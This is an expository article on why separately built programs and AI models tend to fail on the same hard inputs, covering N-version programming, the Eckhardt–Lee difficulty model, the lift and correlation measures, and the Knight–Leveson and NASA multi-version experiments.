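# Why independently built systems fail on the same hard and unusual inputs

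## Separate development and independent failure

Programs and AI models that separate teams build for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. This matters wherever people rely on a second system to make up for the first one's failures. Examples include aircraft and railway control, nuclear reactor shutdown systems and, more recently, one AI model checking another's work or a person trying a second automated service after the first turns them away. Software engineers encountered the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and machine-learning researchers encountered it again in the 2020s, mostly under other names.

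### N-version programming and its counterpart in machine learning

A spare copy of a machine part protects against wear because two copies seldom wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program contains the same programming mistakes as the original, and the same inputs trigger them. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, concluded that each program in a redundant set must be developed separately. He traces the idea of checking one calculation against another to an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who recommended giving the same computation to "separate and independent computers" and thought the check was even better if they used different methods.

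From 1975, Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed this into a procedure called N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the finished versions run side by side on each input. The standards body IEC defines the technique as running at least three versions and taking the majority output. If there is no majority, the whole unit fails. Comparing two versions can show that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so a two-version system that relies on comparison must respond to a disagreement by shutting down safely or starting some other recovery. A reactor can use a simpler arrangement, called a 1-out-of-2 system, in which either version can order a shutdown on its own. This system fails only when both versions fail. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls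 and reactor protection among the real uses of separately written software.

Avizienis's rules forbade direct contact between the teams. A coordinating team answered their questions in writing and kept the correspondence, so that if two versions turned out to have related faults, someone could look for the "fault leak". The leak might be a casual conversation, a flaw in a manual that both teams had read, or a compiler that both had used.

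In machine learning, redundancy usually arises without anyone planning it. Several firms sell speech recognition, and several employers screen job applications by algorithm. The person affected goes from one system to the next, with no vote to combine their outputs, and needs at least one of them to work. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studies this situation with a failure matrix, a table with a row for each person or input, a column for each system, and a 1 wherever a system failed. A row of all 1s is a systemic failure. In the paper's example, three companies consider ten great candidates, and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two people, those two have no job. If each company rejects a different pair, everyone still has an offer. Every company has a 20% error rate in both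 cases, so scoring each system separately, as is usual, does not distinguish them.

### What independence would buy

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, complain of the "profligate" use of the word "independent" and point out that only statistical independence has a formal definition. Separate development concerns how versions were produced, including who wrote them, with what tools, and whether the teams talked, while statistical independence concerns when the versions fail. Versions A and B fail independently if, for an input drawn at random from those that occur in use, learning that A failed does not change the probability that B failed. In symbols, P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

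Suppose two versions of a program, A and B, each fail on one in 1,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, B fails on one in 1,000 of the inputs on which A fails, the same rate as on inputs in general. Both then fail on one input in a million, a thousandfold improvement over a single version for roughly the cost of a second program.

Assuming independence is even more attractive because testing alone can hardly establish a failure rate as low as one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that, to be 99% confident a program fails no more than once in 1,000 inputs, testers need about 4,600 consecutive test inputs without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000, and by the same rule one in a million would take about 4.6 million. If engineers could assume that two versions fail independently, they could test each one to the 1-in-1,000 standard and multiply the two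 rates to estimate how often both fail.

Even a modest departure from independence makes the multiplied failure rate far too low. Suppose that B fails on one in ten of the inputs that defeat A. B still works in nine out of ten cases where A fails, so an engineer comparing the two might well call them very different programs. Yet the pair now fails once in 10,000 inputs, a hundred times the rate calculated by assuming independence. That is still ten times better than either version alone, so evidence against independence is not in itself evidence against redundancy.

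Bishop distinguishes two assumptions about programs developed by separate teams. The weaker is that the teams will make different mistakes, which makes coincident failures, meaning failures of two or more versions on the same input, less likely. The stronger is that the versions' failure probabilities can be multiplied to give the probability of a coincident failure. Keeping teams apart does not guarantee the stronger assumption, and inspecting the programs cannot show whether it holds. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the faults behind coincident failures in Knight and Leveson's programs looked unrelated and were sometimes in completely different parts of the code. Knight and Leveson argue that independence is a statistical property, so only a statistical test can show it.

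*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) uses separate measures for how much the code of two AI-written programs differs and whether the programs fail the same tests. Most direct tests have found evidence against independent failure. Knight and Leveson found such evidence in the 1980s with 27 student-written programs, and *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports 429 coincident failures where independence predicted about 115.

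### Measuring shared failure

Three measures recur in this literature, and one small table can define them. Suppose two versions, A and B, each process the same 1,000 inputs.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| **A succeeds** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The joint failure rate is the share of inputs on which all the versions fail, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. For a pair, machine-learning researchers also call it the double-fault measure, as in Kuncheva and Whitaker's *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (2003). It is the number that matters most to anyone who depends on the pair, but it can be high either because the versions tend to fail on the same inputs or merely because both fail often.

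Lift separates the two by comparing the joint failure rate with the rate expected under independence. A fails on 10% of inputs and B on 5%, so independent versions would fail together on 0.5%, or 5 inputs in 1,000. In the table they fail together on 30, so the lift is 30/5 = 6. A lift of 1 means that the versions fail together as often as independent versions would, and a lift below 1 means that when one fails, the other is less likely than usual to fail. Bishop calls this ratio the dependency factor. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the same ratio for any number of systems. The three employers who reject the same two candidates out of ten shut out 20% of candidates. Independent rejections would shut out 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%, so the lift is 25. When the employers reject different people, the lift is 0, which is better than independence.

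The φ correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two records of failure (1) and success (0). With p_A and p_B for the two failure rates and p_AB for the joint failure rate,

φ = (p_AB − p_A·p_B) / √[p_A(1 − p_A) · p_B(1 − p_B)].

For the table, the correlation is (0.03 − 0.005)/0.0654, or about 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, rearrange the formula to give the joint failure rate as the product of the two failure rates plus a term that grows with the correlation. They also point out how much the joint rate can vary when the two individual rates are fixed. Two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% fail together on 0.5% of inputs if they are independent, and on as many as 5% if the worse system fails on every input that the better one does.

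Lift and φ can give very different impressions of the same pair. The two versions that each failed once in 1,000 inputs and shared a tenth of their failures have a lift of 100 but a φ of only about 0.1. Bommasani and colleagues describe two models that both fail the same two people out of four. Their φ is 1, the maximum, but their lift is only 2, because models that each fail half the time would often fail together by chance. So when systems rarely fail, a correlation that looks negligible can remove most of the benefit expected from independence.

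With more than two versions, people often report the average correlation over all pairs, but Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this average cannot determine how often every model fails at once. For example, if three versions each fail on 10 of 100 inputs and every pair shares 4 failures, every pairwise φ is one third. The joint failure rate is 4% if all the pairs share the same 4 inputs, but zero if each pair shares a different 4.

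### Identical failures

None of these measures accounts for what the wrong outputs were. If two of three versions fail on the same input and give different wrong outputs, there is no majority, so the operator learns that something is wrong. If they give the same wrong output, the vote selects it over the correct one. A coincident failure in which the versions give the same wrong output is called an identical failure, and comparing outputs cannot detect it when every version takes part.

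Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, note that unrelated faults can lead to the same wrong answer, and that they must when a program has only two possible outputs. For example, if a reactor needs to be shut down, the only wrong output is to leave it running. Gorbett and colleagues study the same situation in AI oversight, where two models judge whether a claim is true. If both accept a false claim, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a true one.

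Systems that fail on the same input often give the same wrong answer, even when several wrong answers are possible. On a question with three wrong options, two failing models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 97% agreement for two of Meta's Llama models, though one was probably built on the other, so they hardly count as separately developed. In a test of Colombian law described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question gave the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All the models failed together on only 1.6% of the questions, yet a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. Weak models among the 15 may explain part of the shortfall, but the vote would have lost much less accuracy if the wrong answers had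 been scattered across the options.

Whether a system can safely stop determines how much worse identical failures are than differing ones. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis, objected to Knight and Leveson counting a three-version system as failed whenever a majority of its versions failed, even if their outputs differed. In his view, the system gives a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a program that produces no output has also failed, since otherwise aborting every time would make any program perfectly reliable. They are right about a flight-control system, which has to keep working, but Joseph's distinction is the one that matters for the safety of a reactor that can shut down whenever its versions disagree.

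### Rare, hard and costly inputs

The phrases "in the tail" and "edge cases", commonly used to describe where systems fail, combine three properties of an input that do not always occur together.

The input profile Q(x) gives the probability that each possible input x occurs in use, and an input is rare if its Q(x) is small. Many faults show up only on rare inputs. *Data Diversity* starts from the observation that program faults often cause failure only under special conditions. However, an input that is rare across all users may be common for one of them. For example, a speech recogniser may seldom receive speech in a particular accent, but a customer with that accent uses it every time they speak to the system.

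An input may instead be hard, meaning that many versions fail on it. The difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a version drawn at random from the population of possible versions fails on input x. A common input can be harder than a rare one. In an invented example of five inputs that Littlewood and colleagues use, 30% of versions fail on the rarest input, while 70% fail on an input that occurs nine times as often. Difficulty depends on both the input and the population of versions. Toups and colleagues stress that what is hard for one class of models may be easy for another, or for people.

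An input may also be one on which failure is especially harmful. A reactor-protection program that misses a real emergency does far more harm than one that orders a needless shutdown, whether or not the emergency was difficult to recognise. If c(x) is the harm done when every version fails on x, and J(x) is the probability that they all fail on it, the expected harm from joint failure is the sum over all inputs of Q(x) × J(x) × c(x). The joint failure rate is the same sum without c(x). Two pairs of versions can therefore have the same joint failure rate and the same lift even if one pair fails together on trivial inputs and the other on emergencies.

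Separately built systems share failures on hard inputs partly by definition, since a hard input is one on which many versions fail. It is still unclear whether versions fail together on these inputs more often than their individual failure rates would suggest, and whether hard inputs are also rare and harmful to get wrong. If they are, a second system gives the least protection where people most need it, and tests on everyday inputs will do little to reveal the problem.

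## How variation in difficulty makes separate systems fail together

Two teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are likely to be harder than others for both teams. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this observation into a probability model in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They assume that the teams work in complete isolation and prove that, even then, the programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

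They illustrate the idea with coins. Suppose two similar coins each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. Instead, both land tails 16% of the time under the first condition and 36% under the second, which averages 26%. The coins don't influence each other, but they are always tossed under the same condition, and the 11 points gained under the second outweigh the 9 points lost under the first.

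### Random inputs and random programs

In the software version of this argument, the input takes the place of the condition. The next input is x with probability Q(x).

The program is also uncertain, because a team working from a given specification might write any of many programs, with different faults. Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that could have been written. Salako and Strigini (2013) explain in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?* that the specification, the methods and the choice of developers determine how probable each program is, but not which one results.

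Let P(π) be the probability that a team produces program π, and let ω(π, x) be 1 if that program fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds. The difficulty function adds up the probabilities of all the programs that fail on x:

θ(x) = Σ P(π) · ω(π, x), summed over all programs π.

If 1,000 teams each wrote the program and 30 of the programs failed on x, θ(x) would be about 0.03. Some programs respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Salako and Strigini note that a probability can replace the 1 or 0 for these programs.

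Eckhardt and Lee called θ(x) the "intensity of coincident errors". The later term is "difficulty", which covers anything that makes failure likely, whether or not a person would find the input puzzling. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of ‘difficulty’ variation on the probability of coincident failure*, apply the same reasoning to the hardware that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In this sense, an emergency that requires many pieces of equipment to work is harder than one that requires few.

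Separate development now has an exact meaning, which is that the program one team produces has no bearing on which program the other team produces. For a given input x, the first version fails with probability θ(x), and the second fails with probability θ(x) whatever the first one did. Therefore

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) · θ(x) = θ(x)².

This is conditional independence. For any one given input, knowing that one version fails says nothing about whether the other does.

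### From one input to all of them

In use, inputs arrive according to the input profile, so the failure rate of a single version is the average of θ(x), weighted by how often each input occurs:

P(one version fails) = Σ Q(x) · θ(x) = E[θ].

The joint failure rate of two versions is the weighted average of θ(x)²:

P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) · θ(x)² = E[θ²].

If the versions failed independently, the joint rate would be (E[θ])², the square of the average. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance:

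P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ), where Var(θ) = Σ Q(x) · (θ(x) − E[θ])².

The variance is an average of squared quantities, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if θ(x) has the same value for every input that can occur. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, an engineer who multiplies two failure rates is therefore implicitly assuming that every input is equally hard.

The same result follows from asking what one failure reveals. Suppose the first version fails on an input that nobody has examined. The failure is evidence that the input is a hard one, since hard inputs cause more failures. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the input was x changes from Q(x) to Q(x)·θ(x)/E[θ], which is higher than before if x is harder than average and lower if x is easier. Averaging the second version's chance of failure over these revised probabilities gives

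P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ²]/E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ].

Littlewood and colleagues derive this formula in their review. Its last term is how much the second version's failure probability rises when we learn that the first one failed. If we already know the input, we learn nothing more about the second version from the first one's failure. So versions can fail independently on each input and still fail together more often overall than their separate failure rates would suggest.

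Dividing the joint rate by (E[θ])² gives the lift, which is 1 + Var(θ)/(E[θ])². The lift therefore depends on how large the variation in difficulty is relative to the average, and it can be very high even if no input is especially hard. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty, so they invented a distribution they thought realistic. In this distribution, 98.98% of inputs cause no failures, and each of the rest causes between 1% and 10% of versions to fail. A single version fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Nine out of ten versions handle even the hardest input correctly, yet the formula gives a joint failure rate for two versions of about 6 in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if they failed independently.

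Eckhardt and Lee used this distribution to calculate how well majority voting would perform. Five versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion required 17 versions, whereas 5 would be enough under independence.

### An example with five inputs

The five-input example from Littlewood and colleagues shows the calculation in full. Development can produce only four programs, and the table gives the probability of each. A 1 means the program fails on that input.

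| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How often the input occurs, Q(x)** | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| **Program 1 (probability 0.1)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Program 2 (probability 0.2)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Program 3 (probability 0.4)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Program 4 (probability 0.3)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Difficulty, θ(x)** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

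Programs 1, 2 and 3 all fail on x₄, so its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. No program fails on x₁, which makes up 99% of use.

The average difficulty, weighted by how often each input occurs, gives a single-version failure rate of 0.0058. The weighted average of the squared difficulties gives a joint failure rate of 0.0037. If failures were independent, the joint rate would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, so the lift is about 110. The variance in difficulty accounts for 99% of the joint rate.

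Before anyone sees a failure, the next input is almost certainly x₁, and a version has a 0.58% chance of failing. Once the first version has failed, the input cannot be x₁, and the probability that it is x₄ rises from 0.45% to 54%. The second version then has a 64% chance of failing too, so adding it prevents only 36% of the failures that a single version would have.

Much of the lift comes from x₁, the input that never causes a failure. Suppose a user of the same programs never encounters x₁ but receives the other four inputs in the same proportions as before. A single version would fail on 58% of this user's inputs, and two versions would fail together on 37%, compared with 34% if their failures were independent. The lift falls from 110 to 1.1, although the programs and the difficulty of each input are unchanged. A high lift can therefore mean just that most inputs are easy, and a test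 of only hard inputs can make versions look almost independent.

### Adding versions leaves the hardest inputs

The argument extends directly to any number of versions. Eckhardt and Lee's general formula covers systems that fail when at least some chosen number of their versions fail. If a system fails only when all N of its versions do, the probability that it fails on input x is θ(x)^N, and its failure rate over all inputs is

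P(all N fail) = Σ Q(x) · θ(x)^N = E[θ^N].

Each input's share of the remaining failures is Q(x)·θ(x)^N divided by this total. The formula includes the input's frequency, Q(x), once, but its difficulty, θ(x), once for every version. As the number of versions grows, the remaining failures therefore concentrate on the hardest inputs. The figures for the five-input example are as follows.

| | 1 version | 2 versions | 5 versions |
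|---|---|---|---|
| **Rate at which all fail** | 0.0058 | 0.0037 | 0.0011 |
| **Share on x₂ (θ = 0.1)** | 1.7% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| **Share on x₃ (θ = 0.6)** | 41.4% | 38.9% | 29.1% |
| **Share on x₄ (θ = 0.7)** | 54.3% | 59.6% | 70.8% |
| **Share on x₅ (θ = 0.3)** | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Five versions fail together on about one in 940 inputs. If their failures were independent, they would do so on fewer than one in 100 billion. Each new version also helps a little less than the one before, because the inputs that all the earlier versions fail on are harder. The second version succeeds on 36% of the inputs that the first fails on, and the fifth succeeds on 33% of those that the first four all fail on. With more versions, this proportion falls towards 30%, the share of programs that can handle x₄.

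Adding versions concentrates failures on hard inputs, whether or not they are rare. The rarest input in the example, x₅, falls from 2.6% to 0.1% of failures because most programs can handle it. Rare inputs come to dominate only if they are also hard, but then they can do so very quickly. Suppose that 99% of inputs are routine and each causes one version in 1,000 to fail, while the other 1% are unusual and each causes one version in ten to fail. With a single version, about half of all failures occur on the unusual inputs. With two versions, 99% do. A developer who studied one version's failures would therefore see about as many routine inputs as unusual ones, even though a two-version system would hardly ever fail on a routine input.

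The model does not specify whether failures on hard inputs do more harm than failures on easy ones. If they do, the average failure of a redundant system is more harmful than that of a single version, although the redundant system fails less often.

Adding a version can never raise the failure rate of a system that fails only when all its versions fail, but it can raise the failure rate of a majority vote. If more than half of the possible programs fail on an input, a larger vote is more likely to get that input wrong, and Eckhardt and Lee show that some distributions of difficulty make a large vote less reliable than a single version. The five-input example has such a distribution, because more than half of the possible programs fail on x₃ and more than half fail on x₄. A majority vote of three versions fails at a rate of 0.0063, compared with 0.0058 for one version. As more versions are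 added, the rate rises towards 0.0085, the combined frequency of x₃ and x₄.

### Language models that err independently on each question

Measurements also show that systems can fail independently on each input yet fail together overall. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.51 million answers from 15 language models to questions whose answers can only be estimated, such as how many objects of some kind exist. They formed teams of up to 30 copies of the same model, had the copies answer without communicating, and averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale.

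They split the error of each answer into the model's average error on that question, which all the copies share, and a remainder specific to that answer. Among members of the same team, the remainders were essentially uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.010 and +0.032. But the shared part accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance in error across questions, so averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the copies had shared no error on any question, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

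Copies of one model show no correlation within a question because they draw their answers independently by design. The result for different models is more informative. Errors in their individual answers had a correlation of 0.59 across questions. Mistakes in the answer key could produce this correlation, but Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged only 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by about 5%.

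Variation in difficulty also affects how correlated models appear to be. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) analyses the test results of two groups of language models, one of 72 and one of 451. If the analysis treats every question as equally hard, many pairs of models seem strongly correlated. Once it estimates a difficulty for each question, the correlations shrink substantially, and some become slightly negative. This is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. However, allowing for difficulty explains the joint failures without making them less frequent, so it doesn't help a person whose hard question several models get wrong.

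### Difficulty depends on who builds the versions

If the developers, tools or methods change, so do the probabilities P(π), and the difficulty of any input can change with them.

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by people with programs that 14 language models wrote for the same exercises. The people had submitted their programs to an online programming site before AI coding tools were common. The researchers called a test case hard for a group if more than 20% of its programs failed it, and easy if no more than 5% did. They left out programs that failed every test.

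In an exercise about number sequences, 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases were hard for both the human-written programs and those from smaller models that the researchers ran themselves. All 5,000 were easy for the commercial models' programs. On the 3,725 cases, about 43% of the human-written programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs. In an exercise on factorials, 98 of the 99 test cases were hard for the commercial models' programs, but almost all were easy or of medium difficulty for the human-written ones. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models' programs may have used the wrong output format, in which case the difficulty had little to do with the mathematics.

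In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both versions come from the same population and share one difficulty function. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended this model to versions built by different methods, whose difficulty functions can differ.

### When the teams are not fully isolated

Salako and Strigini distinguish two kinds of common influence. Developers who attended similar schools and use the same reference books may have the same blind spots. This is compatible with the model, which represents a shared blind spot as a group of inputs with high θ(x), because the teams can still err independently on each one.

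An unpredictable event that reaches both teams during the project is another matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a specification contains a misleading sentence about input x. If it does, half of the programs written from it fail on x, and if it doesn't, none do. The difficulty of x is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Two teams with separately written specifications would both fail on x with probability 0.05², or 0.0025. If they work from the same document, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, which is ten times as high. Seeing one version fail on x is now evidence that the document was misleading, so the versions are no longer independent even for a known input. Salako and Strigini show that the general correction is to add a covariance to the formula for each input:

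P(both fail on x) = θ_A(x) · θ_B(x) + C(x),

where θ_A and θ_B are the difficulty functions for the two versions and C(x) measures how far the shared events make x harder for both versions at once. In the example, C(x) is 0.0225.

Isolating the teams completely is not always best. C(x) can be negative, for instance if a manager lets the teams choose their own algorithms but requires the two choices to differ. Communication can also correct misunderstandings, and Salako and Strigini point out that this may lower each version's failure rate by enough to outweigh the increased correlation. Once someone has read the document and knows whether the sentence misleads, the shared event is no longer uncertain, so the difficulty of x for that project is either 0.5 or 0 and conditional independence holds again.

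### Averages and particular pairs

The model's joint failure rate is an average over all the pairs of versions the teams might have produced, but a real project produces only one pair. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, notes that two programs may fail on completely separate sets of inputs, on identical sets, or on sets where one contains the other.

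In the five-input example, the average joint failure rate of 0.0037 is misleading because no possible pair of versions has that rate. In 42% of cases, one team writes program 4 and the other writes one of the first three, and the two versions never fail together. In 36% of cases, each team writes program 2 or program 3. Both versions then fail on the same inputs, so the second provides no protection, and the pair fails at a rate of 0.0085, which is worse than the average single version.

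For the same reason, one pair of systems that never fails together does not refute the model. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing a coin twice and getting two heads, which does not show that the coin is biased. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function* (Bishop and Strigini, 2014) adds that the average joint failure rate can exceed the independence prediction even when most pairs in the population show no positive correlation. A minority of pairs that share many failures is enough to raise the average.

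### Estimating difficulty for a new project

To calculate the joint failure rate from the model, an engineer would need the input profile and the difficulty of every input. Estimating θ(x) directly requires many separately written programs for the same task, but a real project usually pays for only two or three. Researchers have measured difficulty functions for small problems that thousands of people had already solved, but Bishop and Strigini consider such measurement normally impossible for real projects.

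Variation in difficulty can be easier to estimate for hardware than for software. In the reactor system that Bishop and colleagues studied, engineers could sort emergencies into fewer than 20 types and estimate the chance of equipment failure for each. For the software, they could estimate only one overall failure rate, not how it varied between types of emergency.

Partial knowledge of difficulty can at least set limits. If no input defeats more than a fraction θ_max of the population, the joint failure rate of two versions is at most θ_max times the failure rate of one. In the five-input example this gives 0.7 × 0.0058, or 0.0041, not far above the true 0.0037. Bishop and Strigini also derive a limit from the ratio k between the difficulty of the hardest input and that of the easiest:

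lift ≤ (k + 1)²/(4k).

If the hardest input is twice as hard as the easiest, the lift cannot exceed 1.125, and multiplying the failure rates would only slightly underestimate how often the systems fail together. If it is 100 times as hard, the lift can reach 25.5, the lift in the earlier example of routine and unusual inputs. If some inputs never cause any failures, k is infinite and the formula sets no limit. A useful limit therefore requires evidence that even the easiest inputs sometimes cause failures.

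Calculating these limits still requires knowing something about the extremes of difficulty, and Bishop and Strigini acknowledged that there was no credible way to obtain such values for a specific safety application. They tentatively proposed using the amount of code or logic needed to process an input as a stand-in for its difficulty. They conceded that developers may check complicated parts of a program more carefully, so the inputs that need the most code may not be the ones on which most versions fail.

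## Experiments that tested many versions of one program

Researchers have collected many versions of the same program and counted how often the versions fail on the same inputs. The programs came first from students, and later from a programming-contest website and AI coding agents.

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They point out that researchers in two earlier experiments had accepted an output as correct whenever both versions produced it, so a mistake common to both could have gone unnoticed.

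### Twenty-seven programs for a missile interceptor

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simple missile-defence program that came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks them against 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition concerns whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. The radius and the rules for combining the conditions vary between inputs. For each input, the program produces 241 yes-or-no results, including the launch decision. Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of these results differed from the output of a reference program, or if the version crashed.

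An earlier experiment had used the same task, so Knight and Leveson knew which parts of the specification had confused people and rewrote them. Each student worked alone in Pascal and was told not to discuss the project. Students sent questions by email and could consult any book, since separate companies might also use the same books. They all received the same function for comparing decimal numbers to a limited precision, because rounding differences in the earlier experiment had made correct programs appear to disagree.

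A program entered the experiment once it passed 200 random test cases. Each program had to pass a different set, so that the acceptance test would not filter out a mistake many students had made. Between May and September 1984, Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. They regarded each input as an unusual event, such as a new object entering the radar's view. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million would take about 20 years.

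Six versions never failed, and the other 21 each failed at least once. The worst failed on 9,656 of the million inputs, and the average was 702. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

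The number of versions that failed on each input also shows how often a typical pair failed together. Three versions failing on the same input make three pairs that fail together, while eight make 28.

| Versions failing on the input | Number of inputs | Pairs failing together on each | Joint failures of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 551 | 1 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 | 3 | 1,029 |
| 4 | 242 | 6 | 1,452 |
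| 5 | 73 | 10 | 730 |
| 6 | 32 | 15 | 480 |
| 7 | 12 | 21 | 252 |
| 8 | 2 | 28 | 56 |
| **Total** | **1,255** | | **4,550** |

The 27 versions form 351 pairs, so the average pair failed together about 13 times in a million inputs. If failures were independent, the average would be 0.36, so the lift is about 36. Yet 13 is less than 2% of the 702 failures of an average version, and most pairs failed on almost entirely different inputs. If only one of two versions had needed to work, adding the second would have reduced failures by a factor of about 54 on average. Multiplying the failure rates would have given a factor of about 1,900.

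Joint failures were also concentrated on the harder inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. Four or more versions failed on only 361 of the million inputs. These inputs account for 9% of the average version's failures but 65% of the average pair's joint failures. Even on the hardest inputs, at most eight of the students' 27 programs failed.

Pairs of versions varied widely in how often they failed together. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be about 0.3. But in 54 of the 90 pairs that combined a failing version from each university, the two versions never failed together. Knight and Leveson had expected critics to blame the students' similar backgrounds, but every shared fault they identified involved versions from both universities.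 Pairing versions from different universities may have reduced shared failures a little, since the lift calculated from their tables is about 30 for those pairs and 40 for pairs from the same university.

### Similar mistakes and unrelated mistakes

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some faults were ordinary slips. One student typed the wrong array index in one place, and the program failed 1,297 of the million tests. The shared faults were generally more obscure.

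Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. In exact arithmetic the two comparisons are equivalent, but these programs compared numbers only to a limited precision. Near 0°, a small change in the angle hardly changes its cosine. The cosine of 0° is 1 and the cosine of 0.5° is 0.99996, so a program can treat two different angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each version that contained it.

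Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The points are in line if the angle is 0° or 180°, depending on which point is in the middle, but more than one student checked only one of these cases. This mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another. The counts differed because the rest of each program used the result differently. All 37 inputs that made the second version fail also made the first fail.

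Knight and Leveson attribute these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical computing, not to the specification. When they asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Even the student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a version with several faults that other versions also contained.

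Similar mistakes explained only some of the coincident failures, and the rest came from seemingly unrelated faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, so two programmers can make mistakes in different parts and their programs can still fail on the same input.

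A larger project sponsored by NASA produced a second set of programs for studying this. In 1985, 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four universities each wrote a program to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on four triangular faces. Each program had to work out which sensors had failed and estimate the acceleration without them. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues describe the project in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

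In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) examined why these 20 programs failed together. For each fault, they identified the programmers' misconception and the inputs on which it caused a failure. They then tested each pair of versions for independence. They attributed the dependence in 14 pairs to similar misconceptions, and listed another 17 pairs in which unrelated misconceptions made both versions fail on the same inputs.

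The clearest case of a similar misconception involved the program's checks between faces. Four faces form six pairs, and the program checks whether the measurements from each pair agree. A fault on one face should make the three checks that involve it fail, but noise and multiple faults can make four checks fail at once. Five teams did not handle this properly, generally because they assumed it would never happen. Each of their programs then did something different, so they did not all fail on the same inputs. Still, 133 inputs caused four of the five versions to fail, and another 47 caused all five to fail.

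The unrelated misconceptions included using the wrong coordinate system, calculating a threshold incorrectly, and assuming that a vector's length stays the same under a transformation that can change it. These mistakes occur in different calculations, but Walker and Caglayan found that they cause failures on overlapping sets of inputs, those where the sensors are badly misaligned or the program allows little disagreement between them. Presumably, when the sensors are nearly aligned and the tolerance is large, each mistake changes the numbers too little to affect the result.

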